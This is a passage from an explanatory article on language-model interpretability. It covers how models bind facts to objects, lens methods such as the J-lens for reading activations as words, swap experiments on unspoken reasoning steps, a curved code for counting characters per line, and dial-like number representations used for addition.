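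This is the clearest evidence here against a representation of objects apart from their names, since the two pens share a name and the model confuses them. But Llama-3.1-70B usually distinguished them, and both models date from before 2025. The failure concerns removal, so the models may still distinguish the two pens in other respects.

### One fact in two formats

The vector at a word can also describe something mentioned earlier. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vector at "cool" contains both Alice's height and Bob's coolness. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B stores the two in different formats, a current-entity slot and a prior-entity slot. The direction for "this character is tall" is nearly unrelated to the direction for "the previous character is tall".

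The search for the slots used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. The descriptions implied traits such as calmness or bravery. A set of linear probes predicted each character's trait from the vectors at the full stops, and a second component chose which probe to use. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent with one probe, 47.0 with two and 56.3 with four, compared with about 7 for guessing among the 15 traits. The first two slots specialized in the current character and the one before.

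Bogdan and Lindsey then patched or steered each copy to see what the model used it for.

| Question | Copy at Alice's words | Copy at Bob's words |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | used | used |
| Is anyone tall? | used | not used |
| What is the tall character's name? | used | not used |

The copy at Bob's words also helps the model judge whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. When the researchers changed the vector at "cool" to indicate that the previous character was uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict. But changing the same kind of copy had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone had a trait.

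The model can report Alice's height from the copy at her own words. The second copy, at Bob's words, affects comparisons, but the model doesn't use it to answer direct questions. Her height is therefore verbalizable, even though the model reports it from only one of the copies. A probe reading only Bob's words would have missed this difference, because it could recover her height there too.

The limitation appears in behaviour when one word has to take part in two bindings. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepares or consumes what. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered the combined version correctly too, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine how they did it.

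### Objects without words

Language models learn about boxes from text full of the word "box", whereas Othello-GPT learned about a board game from symbols that aren't words. In Othello, a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two others. A record of the moves shows where each new disc goes but not which discs change colour, so a model has to infer that. As Tang and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that probes can recover the state of the game from such a model's activations.

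Each square still has a fixed symbol, so the network does learn with labels, but no symbol in the game record states a disc's colour after several turns. Othello-GPT is therefore evidence that a network can learn the states of objects from sequences without learning a human language. It doesn't show that language models track boxes in the same way, and the failed search for a running record suggests that some don't. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has little need for such a running record when each object is named whenever it moves. They propose this to explain why small models trained on simplified puzzles do work through changes step by step, but it would also fit Othello.

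The binding experiments described above used ordinary names and nouns, or arbitrary labels such as "Box Q", which are close to invented names because the letter carries no information about the box. A stricter test would rename an object partway through: "Box A holds a pen. Box A is now called Box K. What is in Box K?" If both names lead to the same tag, changing that tag should change the answer whichever name the question uses. The same intervention could test whether a description of an unnamed object, such as "the thing I put down first", also leads to its tag.

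## Reading activations as vocabulary words

To patch or swap part of an activation, a researcher first has to guess what it contains. A vocabulary lens doesn't require this guess. It turns an activation from the middle of a model into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens as a description. If "spider" tops the list when the model is asked about the animal that spins webs, the model may well be thinking of spiders. The list alone doesn't show that it is thinking of them in words, because a lens can only output words.

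### Every vector has a word list

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it returns a top ten for any vector. The vocabulary is also much larger than the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. Bochkov's models, for example, had 24 token directions per dimension. If those directions were random, the best match for any vector would score about four standard deviations above the average token by chance.

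Because there are more tokens than dimensions, an activation also has no unique translation into tokens. Suppose a model with only two dimensions has the token vectors "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1) and "pet" = (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) can then be written as two parts "cat" plus two parts "dog", as two parts "pet", or as one part of each. All three words score well, and the numbers don't determine which of them, if any, matches what the model represents.

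Being able to write an activation as a sum of words is not by itself evidence about the model. The word list becomes evidence when it contains a specific word the researcher predicted, or when changing the activation along a listed word's direction changes the model's answer in a predictable way.

### Concepts as differences between words

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, used pairs of output words to make precise the idea that a model encodes a concept along a direction. They start from the last step of the model, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

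*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)).

Here λ(*x*) is the model's final vector for the text *x*, and γ(*y*) is the unembedding vector for the token *y*. Take a concept with two values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "he" and "she". The concept has a direction *g* if, for every pair,

γ(female word) − γ(male word) = α*g*, with α > 0.

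The differences may vary in length but must all point the same way. If they do, a single change to the model's final vector shifts the odds in the same direction for every pair. Adding a vector δ to λ(*x*) changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by δ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α(δ · *g*). Any δ that favours "queen" over "king" therefore also favours "she" over "he". A good δ should not affect unrelated concepts, such as whether the next word is English or French.

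A model's outputs don't determine the angles between its concept directions. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the transpose of *A*⁻¹ changes the angles but leaves all the scores the same. Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which the directions for concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this choice unifies three versions of the hypothesis: that the word pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a direction can change it. Park and colleagues found such directions in LLaMA-2.

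The definition covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no specific token pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gives the Golden Gate Bridge as another difficult case, presumably because it has no opposite. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

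A direction found this way is shared across words, since "queen" and "she" both contribute to it. But the method starts from output words, so it can't find a concept that no pair of words expresses. Success with this method shows that some concepts are more general than single words, but not that they are independent of the vocabulary.

### Three ways to read a middle layer

The logit lens reads an activation *h* from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. With *W* for the unembedding matrix and "norm" for the rescaling that comes just before it, this is

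logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

Reading activations directly as vocabulary words assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is reasonable in late layers but less so in earlier ones. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a transformation at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

To build the J-lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) how a small change to an activation would alter the model's final vectors. The answer for one text is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a final vector changes per unit of change in each number of *h*. For each layer *l*, they averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts, over the positions *t* where the change could occur, and over the same and all later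 positions *t*′:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The lens then applies this matrix before the unembedding:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*)).

Replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of *WJ*ₗ is a J-lens vector, the direction for one token at that layer.

The averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the text. In a question about legs, more "spider" in the activation may mainly raise the score of "8". Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the general tendency to make the model output "spider" at some point.

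The three lenses give different results on a question whose answer is the colour of Mars. Layer numbers are percentages of the network's depth, from 0 to 100.

| Lens | Readout in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Meaningless fragments before layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On six sets of prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's answer, so it picks up early signs of the answer and misses the intermediate step. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, typing errors and translation. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next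 token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a strength. The comparison favours lenses in general, since every intermediate step was a concept with a single-token name.

### Exchanging two words inside an activation

The swap that changed Claude's answer from eight legs to six works as follows. For a source word *s* and a target word *t*, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix *V* and compute how much of each the activation contains:

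*c* = *V*⁺*h*, *h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

The pseudoinverse of *V*, *V*⁺, gives the amounts of the two vectors that best account for *h*, and σ swaps those amounts. The part of *h* outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

A small example shows why dot products alone are not enough. Let "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), two vectors that overlap because the words are related. An activation of (3, 0, 5) contains three parts "spider", no "ant", and 5 units of something else. Its dot product is 3 with "spider" and 1.8 with "ant", so "ant" would appear in a ranked list even though the activation contains none of it. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 and 0. Swapping "spider" for "ant" then gives (1.8, 2.4, 5), which contains three parts "ant" and the same 5 units of something else.

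The same overlap may explain some of the words in ordinary readouts. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After Claude had read eight animal names, the readout filled with animal words, including some that had not yet appeared. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the words that belong to it. But a single representation of the category, not tied to any word, could produce a similar list if it overlapped with the direction for each animal word.

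### What the model can report

When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said soccer. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and swapping the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model say rugby. The swap was almost certain to work, because Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from directions that make a model say particular words. A harder test starts with a representation of the concept made without the lens.

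The researchers made a concept vector by recording the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was the closest match they could make by adding up 16 J-lens vectors with no negative weights.

The J-space is the set of all activations that can be built in this way from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The limit is essential because with enough vectors one could build almost any activation. The figure of 25 comes from adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors at which this happened was around 25.

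The J-space part of a concept vector accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance. Swapping this part between two concepts still put the target among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent, and swapping pure J-lens vectors in 88 per cent.

The J-space part holds 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, so it has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length so that the larger remainder wouldn't have an advantage. The resulting percentages therefore compare the two parts at equal strength and don't show how much each contributes at its natural size.

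Another control addressed indirect effects, since changing the remainder at one layer could lead later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space. The researchers repeated the exchange while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their values from an undisturbed run, and the remainder's small effect disappeared.

A second kind of report gave similar results. The researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it was. When they added the direction for "lightning" throughout the question, Claude named lightning only at the point in its reply where it identified the thought. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as a pure J-lens vector. The rest of the concept vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

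### Steps that the model never states

It isn't surprising that word directions control reports, since reports have to end in a word. Two-hop questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", are more informative because the intermediate concept (spider) appears in neither the question nor the answer. On 50 such questions, replacing the intermediate word's direction with that of another word made the answer for the new word the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

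The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction already contains part of the "8" direction. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers, starting at various depths. If swapping the intermediate word had worked only because its direction contained part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, so the model used the concept before it had the answer.

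They then repeated the split on probes for unspoken concepts. To build each probe, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of each probe, now a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance.

| What the researchers exchanged | Report: target in the top five | Two-hop questions: target answer ranked first |
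|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | no effect | 6% |

In 28 per cent of cases, changing only what the word directions failed to capture changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the drop to 6 per cent that even this effect passes through the J-space.

The control doesn't quite establish that. Suppose the original concept is China and the replacement is France. Holding the J-space at its undisturbed values keeps "China" there at full strength, while the remainder now represents France. The answer could stay with China because the J-space has the stronger influence, even if the remainder has its own route to the answer. Setting the J-space to a neutral value, halfway between the two countries, would be a better test. Still, the J-space does have more influence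 than the remainder. When the researchers swapped only the J-space part, the answer changed in 61 per cent of trials, even though the remainder still represented China.

Other experiments also indicate that the word directions take part in reasoning. When Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", "21" reached the top of the J-lens readout first, then "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only near the end. Activation patching, which doesn't use the lens, located the steps at the same depths. In a rhyming couplet, Claude planned to end the second line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", Claude wrote "the morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

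The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements were hardly affected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it didn't have to keep every step in its activations. The model can do some tasks without the word directions, even when those tasks use the same information, as with the line breaks and the fluent Spanish continuation described earlier.

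Swapping one word for another in the activation also worked across different questions, though unevenly. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It usually failed when the original word was only weakly present in the activation.

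### Word-like codes, or a lens made of words

This evidence could mean that Claude reasons in a code made of words, or that it reasons with concepts and the J-lens finds only those that happen to lie near a token.

Some evidence for a word-like code doesn't depend on the readouts. The MLP layers in the middle of the network amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They gave no such boost to the output directions of individual MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that word directions serve as a common format that many parts of the network can read.

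They also fed the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it switched sharply to one country or the other. We would expect this sharp switch from a code of separate words, and J-lens readouts also begin to make sense at layer 38. However, the concepts of France and China are as distinct as the words, so a network that used concepts could show the same switch.

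The case for the second reading starts with the remainder, which contains whatever the J-lens vectors failed to match, including any traces of topic and phrasing left after averaging. If it also contained a small wordless representation of China, these irrelevant traces would dilute it, and exchanging the whole remainder would test it poorly. The J-space part is a blend of 16 or 25 token directions rather than a single word, so it can approximate a concept that none of those tokens names.

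Some of the study's results also suggest that the J-lens only approximates what the model uses. In some layers, the MLPs amplified the sparse autoencoder directions most closely aligned with the J-space more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these directions may be closer to the ones the model actually uses because they don't have to correspond to single tokens. The findings on number words also fit this explanation. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may have directions for them that don't match the tokens.

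Under the heading "Thinking in words", Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why word directions might really be privileged. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so every computation has to end in words, and a format aligned with the vocabulary needs little translation. The second is that words may be convenient because they also make up most of the model's input. If the first explanation is right, models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that their account may be incomplete and that the workspace may contain more than the J-space.

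An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the study suggested another reason why concepts might end up near words. Many parts of a network have to use the same direction for "basketball", but it matters little which direction that is. Training on different texts would push the network toward many inconsistent directions, but the direction that makes the model say "basketball" would recur, so the network would end up using it. The reviewer still thought a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens very unlikely. Many models split numbers into digits, so "22" has no token of its own, but a model that computes with 22 probably has a direction for it.

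The second reading fits the evidence better as a description of the lens, but the first is partly right about the model. The directions that carry intermediate steps do lie close to the directions for saying the corresponding words, a result that the design of the two-hop experiment did not guarantee. The stronger claim, that the intermediate steps are made of those word directions, is not yet supported.

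### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so "blackmail", which Claude's tokenizer splits, shows up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that a readout is an unordered list. For a text about two boxes, it could include "pen" and "ball" without showing which box holds each object. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognize.

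Their remedy for the single-token limit is the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word *w*, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get μ(*w*), then computed

*t*(*w*) = (Σ + *kI*)⁻¹(μ(*w*) − μ),

where μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how activations vary in general, and *kI* is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse plays down directions in which activations vary a great deal anyway. What remains is the direction that best separates passages about to say *w* from the rest. Under idealized assumptions, including that activations follow a bell curve, this direction equals the average effect of the activation on the probability of saying *w*, which is close to what the J-lens measures.

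With the template lens, researchers could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not change it. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as its name grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. The researchers found the same pattern when they swapped concepts in 112 pairs.

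This is the study's best evidence on whether the model's working concepts need their own tokens, and it suggests that they don't. Claude uses the concept of Tchaikovsky much as it uses the concept of spiders, although the name is not a single token. But this doesn't show that concepts can exist without words, because the name is still a word and the method requires a list of words in advance. Like the tuned lens, the method sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and a few irrelevant words appear in its readouts for many different texts. Another version trains a second model to propose whole phrases, which brings the method closer to free-text description.

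### Tests on other models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights, but Anthropic released code for fitting the J-lens to open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, includes a demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. The demonstration uses one prompt and no intervention, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

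The invited reviewer and two colleagues ran a more extensive replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They averaged over only 25 texts and reproduced several of the main results, though the boundaries between groups of layers were less clean than in Claude. On some questions, swapping the answer's direction worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word's. The control that separated the two in Claude therefore gave a less clear result in Qwen, which matters for the argument about reasoning. The replication is preliminary and informally published, but it makes it unlikely that the J-lens works only on Anthropic's models.

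An attempt on two versions of GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, had the opposite result. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger, and fitting it to more text did not help. But the main measure was how well each lens predicted the model's next token, and the J-lens is also the worst lens for that in Claude. The experimenter then tested predictions of the next few tokens, where the J-lens might be expected to do better. It did worse there too, which is harder to dismiss. The experiment shows that the J-lens isn't a better predictor for every model. It didn't test the claims about reasoning, because it never looked for unspoken intermediate steps or exchanged any directions. The models were also small, with at most 355 million parameters.

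A lens can score well by favouring common tokens, whatever the activation contains. In the GPT-2 experiment, keeping only the largest one per cent of the numbers in the J-lens matrix raised its score enough to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choice was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

The Qwen group found words in the model's activations that describe what the model is doing instead of what the text is about, which they call meta-tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so a lens can show ideas that would take several tokens in English. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed 什么意思 ("what does this mean"). One such sentence was the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," which Qwen normally explained. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the directions for 什么意思 and three similar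 phrases, the model praised the nutritional value of eggs instead.

Pushing along random directions had little or no effect, even after a similar search for the strongest push that left the answers coherent. But deleting the phrase's direction generally did nothing. The researchers think the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so deleting it leaves part of the model's direction in place. Another possibility is that a strong push disrupts something nearby. The researchers chose their published examples by hand, and another language model judged whether the answers recognized the pun.

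Their arithmetic test separates the word from the working representation more clearly. When Qwen had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd", short for greatest common divisor, appeared in the J-lens. This hints at a standard method of multiplying the two numbers and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the answer is 2,430 ÷ 9 = 270. Changing the activation along the "gcd" direction had no causal effect. The researchers then averaged activations over problems with the same divisor to get a different set of directions. When they used these to replace 9 with 3, Qwen answered 810, which is 2,430 ÷ 3.

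The word in the readout correctly indicated what the model was computing, but the model did not use that word's direction in the computation. The result comes from one model and one kind of sum, and the researchers don't claim that this is the only method Qwen uses. They then searched automatically for more meta-tokens across prose, mathematics, legal texts and programming sessions, and found only a handful of candidates, perhaps because few such operations have a single-token name.

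## Information and reasoning steps without a word form

Qwen's arithmetic is one candidate for non-verbal representation. Stronger candidates are the representations of quantities that a model uses constantly but rarely has to name, such as the number of characters on the current line.

### Counting characters on a curve

Much of the text that models learn from, including emails, court rulings and source code, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. It has to do this from a sequence of tokens of different lengths, without an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this.

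In one example, the line limit is 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model makes this decision in four steps.

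1. In the first two layers, attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. At each line break, the model records the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Further heads compare the current count with that width to estimate how many characters are left.
4. Near the end of the network, the model compares the characters left with the length of the word it is about to write.

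A linear probe can predict the count from the activations after layer 1 almost perfectly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. This curve is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth shape within a larger space.

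Representing the counts along a curve avoids two problems. If all 150 counts lay along one direction, with enough distance between 41 and 42 to tell them apart, the vector for 150 would have to be very long. If each count had its own direction, the counts would take up 150 dimensions.

A curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. Suppose, as a simplification, that the count *i* sits on a circle at the angle ω*i*, so that its vector is *v*(*i*) = (cos ω*i*, sin ω*i*), and that the line width *k* has the same code. An attention head can rotate the count's vector by the angle ωε and then take the dot product with the width's vector:

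*v*(*i* + ε) · *v*(*k*) = cos(ω(*k* − *i* − ε)).

The result is largest when exactly ε characters are left. If the count *i* and the width *k* were represented as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product *ik* has no peak near the end of the line. In Claude, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head transformed them, and close to 1 for the best-matching pairs afterward. Several heads apply different rotations because the output of one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

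Interventions show that the model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions at an early layer seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model wrote the word or broke the line.

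*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) complicates this account. Deleting a fitted helix (a spring-shaped curve) at one layer had little effect on line breaks within the main range of widths, but increased the error as lines got wider. The model may have a second way to count, or the helix may describe only part of how the model represents the count. Before additional training, the helix fitted the activations poorly over counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18).

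The curve's shape doesn't show whether the count is tied to number words. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but the words "forty-one" and "forty-two" might too, so a test has to look for the words themselves.

### Asking for the count

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, number words were missing from the J-lens while Claude was breaking lines and appeared when the researchers asked for a line's length. The experiment covered eleven passages and included a third task, in which Claude had to give the first letter of the length written as a word. In a second run, the researchers used the J-lens directions to replace every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

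| Task | Number words in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | breaks lines at about the right column | unchanged |
| Give the line length | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the other passages showed the same pattern. The first-letter task is especially informative because its answer contains no number. Number words still appeared in the activations, and changing them changed the letter Claude gave, so they did more than prepare Claude to say a number.

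The main evidence is that the activation contained no number words while Claude was using the length of the line. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence, because the swap had almost nothing to exchange and so could hardly have moved them.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the reported count comes from the same representation that controls the line breaks. Claude might count again by another method when asked. A direct test would move the count along the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and then ask Claude for the length of the line. If the reported number moved too, the curve would be the source of both the report and the line breaks. The existing evidence comes from different models, since the work on the curve used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the J-lens experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

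Weak evidence suggests that Claude translates a curved code into words. When researchers asked it to count the characters in each line silently, "forty" appeared in the readout at the end of a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". We would expect this blur if the words came from a curve on which neighbouring counts overlap. In Haiku, probes for the count were typically off by about five characters. The translation was also unreliable in Claude Opus 4.5, where the top-ranked number in the readout matched the true width between 14 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

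### Properties that the model uses without naming them

Results for grammar are similar. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When the question was about the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same text. Claude also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect rarely or never appeared in the readout unless the question was about dialect.

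In the Spanish passages described earlier, by contrast, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task, but Claude relied on it only for some tasks. Swapping the directions for "Spanish" and "French" changed Claude's answers when it had to name an author, the word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the country's currency before the euro (from the peseta to the franc). After the swap, Claude still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still detected the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage.

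This result is weaker evidence for a non-verbal format than the line breaks are. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the passage was still in Spanish. Claude may have a separate, wordless representation of the language, or it may have continued in Spanish because the preceding words were Spanish. The line-width passages don't state the number of characters in a line, so Claude could not have copied it.

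A better test measured both kinds of representation at once. The researchers gave Claude JavaScript code to read and told it to imagine the code was Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the J-lens. They also trained a probe to recognize real Python code and removed the part of the probe that a few J-lens directions could account for. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each property.

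The instruction typically raised the score of the property's name by several standard deviations, but it moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six. For example, past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of words. So either the word or the rest of the representation can change while the other stays the same.

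The word "past" and the information about tense are therefore separable by the definition used here. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the particular direction it found. But Claude does choose the right tense, so it must use information about tense in some form.

In another experiment, a word's direction mattered more for avoiding the word than for saying it. Claude read 63 descriptions, including one of a trip that involved croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers deleted the direction for the implied concept, here "France", from the first third of the layers in which the J-lens gives meaningful readouts. Claude could still name France when asked which country the text described. But when asked for a country that the text did not describe, it wrongly said France about five times as often as before. The result shows that naming a concept doesn't require its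 word direction at every stage. Claude may still have used a word direction to name France, because later layers may have worked out "France" again from the clues.

### Features that don't point to a word

These experiments each test a property that the researchers chose in advance. For a broader survey, they turned to the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and checked whether a few tokens scored far above the rest. Their measure was excess kurtosis:

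κ = average of ((*s* − *m*)/σ)⁴ − 3,

where *s* is a token's score, and *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. It is zero when the scores follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens stand out.

| What the SAE feature responds to | κ |
|---|---|
| Numerical limits and ranges | 20.9 |
| First digit of a page range in an academic citation | 0.5 |
| Loop variable that counts down in computer code | 0.3 |
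| Section heading in an academic paper | 0.3 |

The highest-scoring tokens for the limits feature included "limit", "limits" and "lím". The feature responded to phrases such as "strictly positive", even when Claude wasn't about to write the word "limit". For the other three features, the highest-scoring tokens had no apparent connection with what the features responded to.

Some features have a high κ only because they make the model produce a particular next word. Without these, at most about 15 per cent of the features at any layer were closely aligned with a few word directions. The features with the lowest κ mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping.

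*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes these features as encoding "no nameable concept". This is too strong, since "the first digit of a page range" names one of them quite precisely. English has no single word for it, but even a concept with an ordinary name could have a low κ if that name is several tokens long. SAE features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder, and one feature may combine things that the model represents separately. The 15 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many of Claude's concepts are verbal.

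### Numbers as positions on dials

Numbers have names, but a model may arrange them by quantity. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

They found that the vector for a number *a* is well described by a straight line and four circles, or dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In their formula, *h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*), the matrix *C* places these components in the model's activation space, and

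*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100].

They call this shape a generalized helix because it combines movement along a line with movement around circles. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial. For 27 + 58, this gives the following positions, with whole turns left out.

| Component | 27 | 58 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
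| Dial of 2 | 1/2 turn | 0 | 1/2 turn | the answer is odd |
| Dial of 5 | 2/5 turn | 3/5 turn | 0 | it is divisible by 5 |
| Dial of 10 | 7/10 turn | 8/10 turn | 5/10 turn | its last digit is 5 |
| Dial of 100 | 27/100 turn | 58/100 turn | 85/100 turn | its last two digits are 85 |
| Line | 27 | 58 | 85 | its approximate size |

The dial of 100 would be enough to tell apart the numbers from 0 to 99 if the model could read it exactly, but 84 and 85 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, compared with 36 degrees on the dial of 10. The line distinguishes 85 from 185, which have the same position on every dial.

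Adding the vectors for 27 and 58 does not add their angles. That requires multiplication, as in the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers' vectors to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into the answer.

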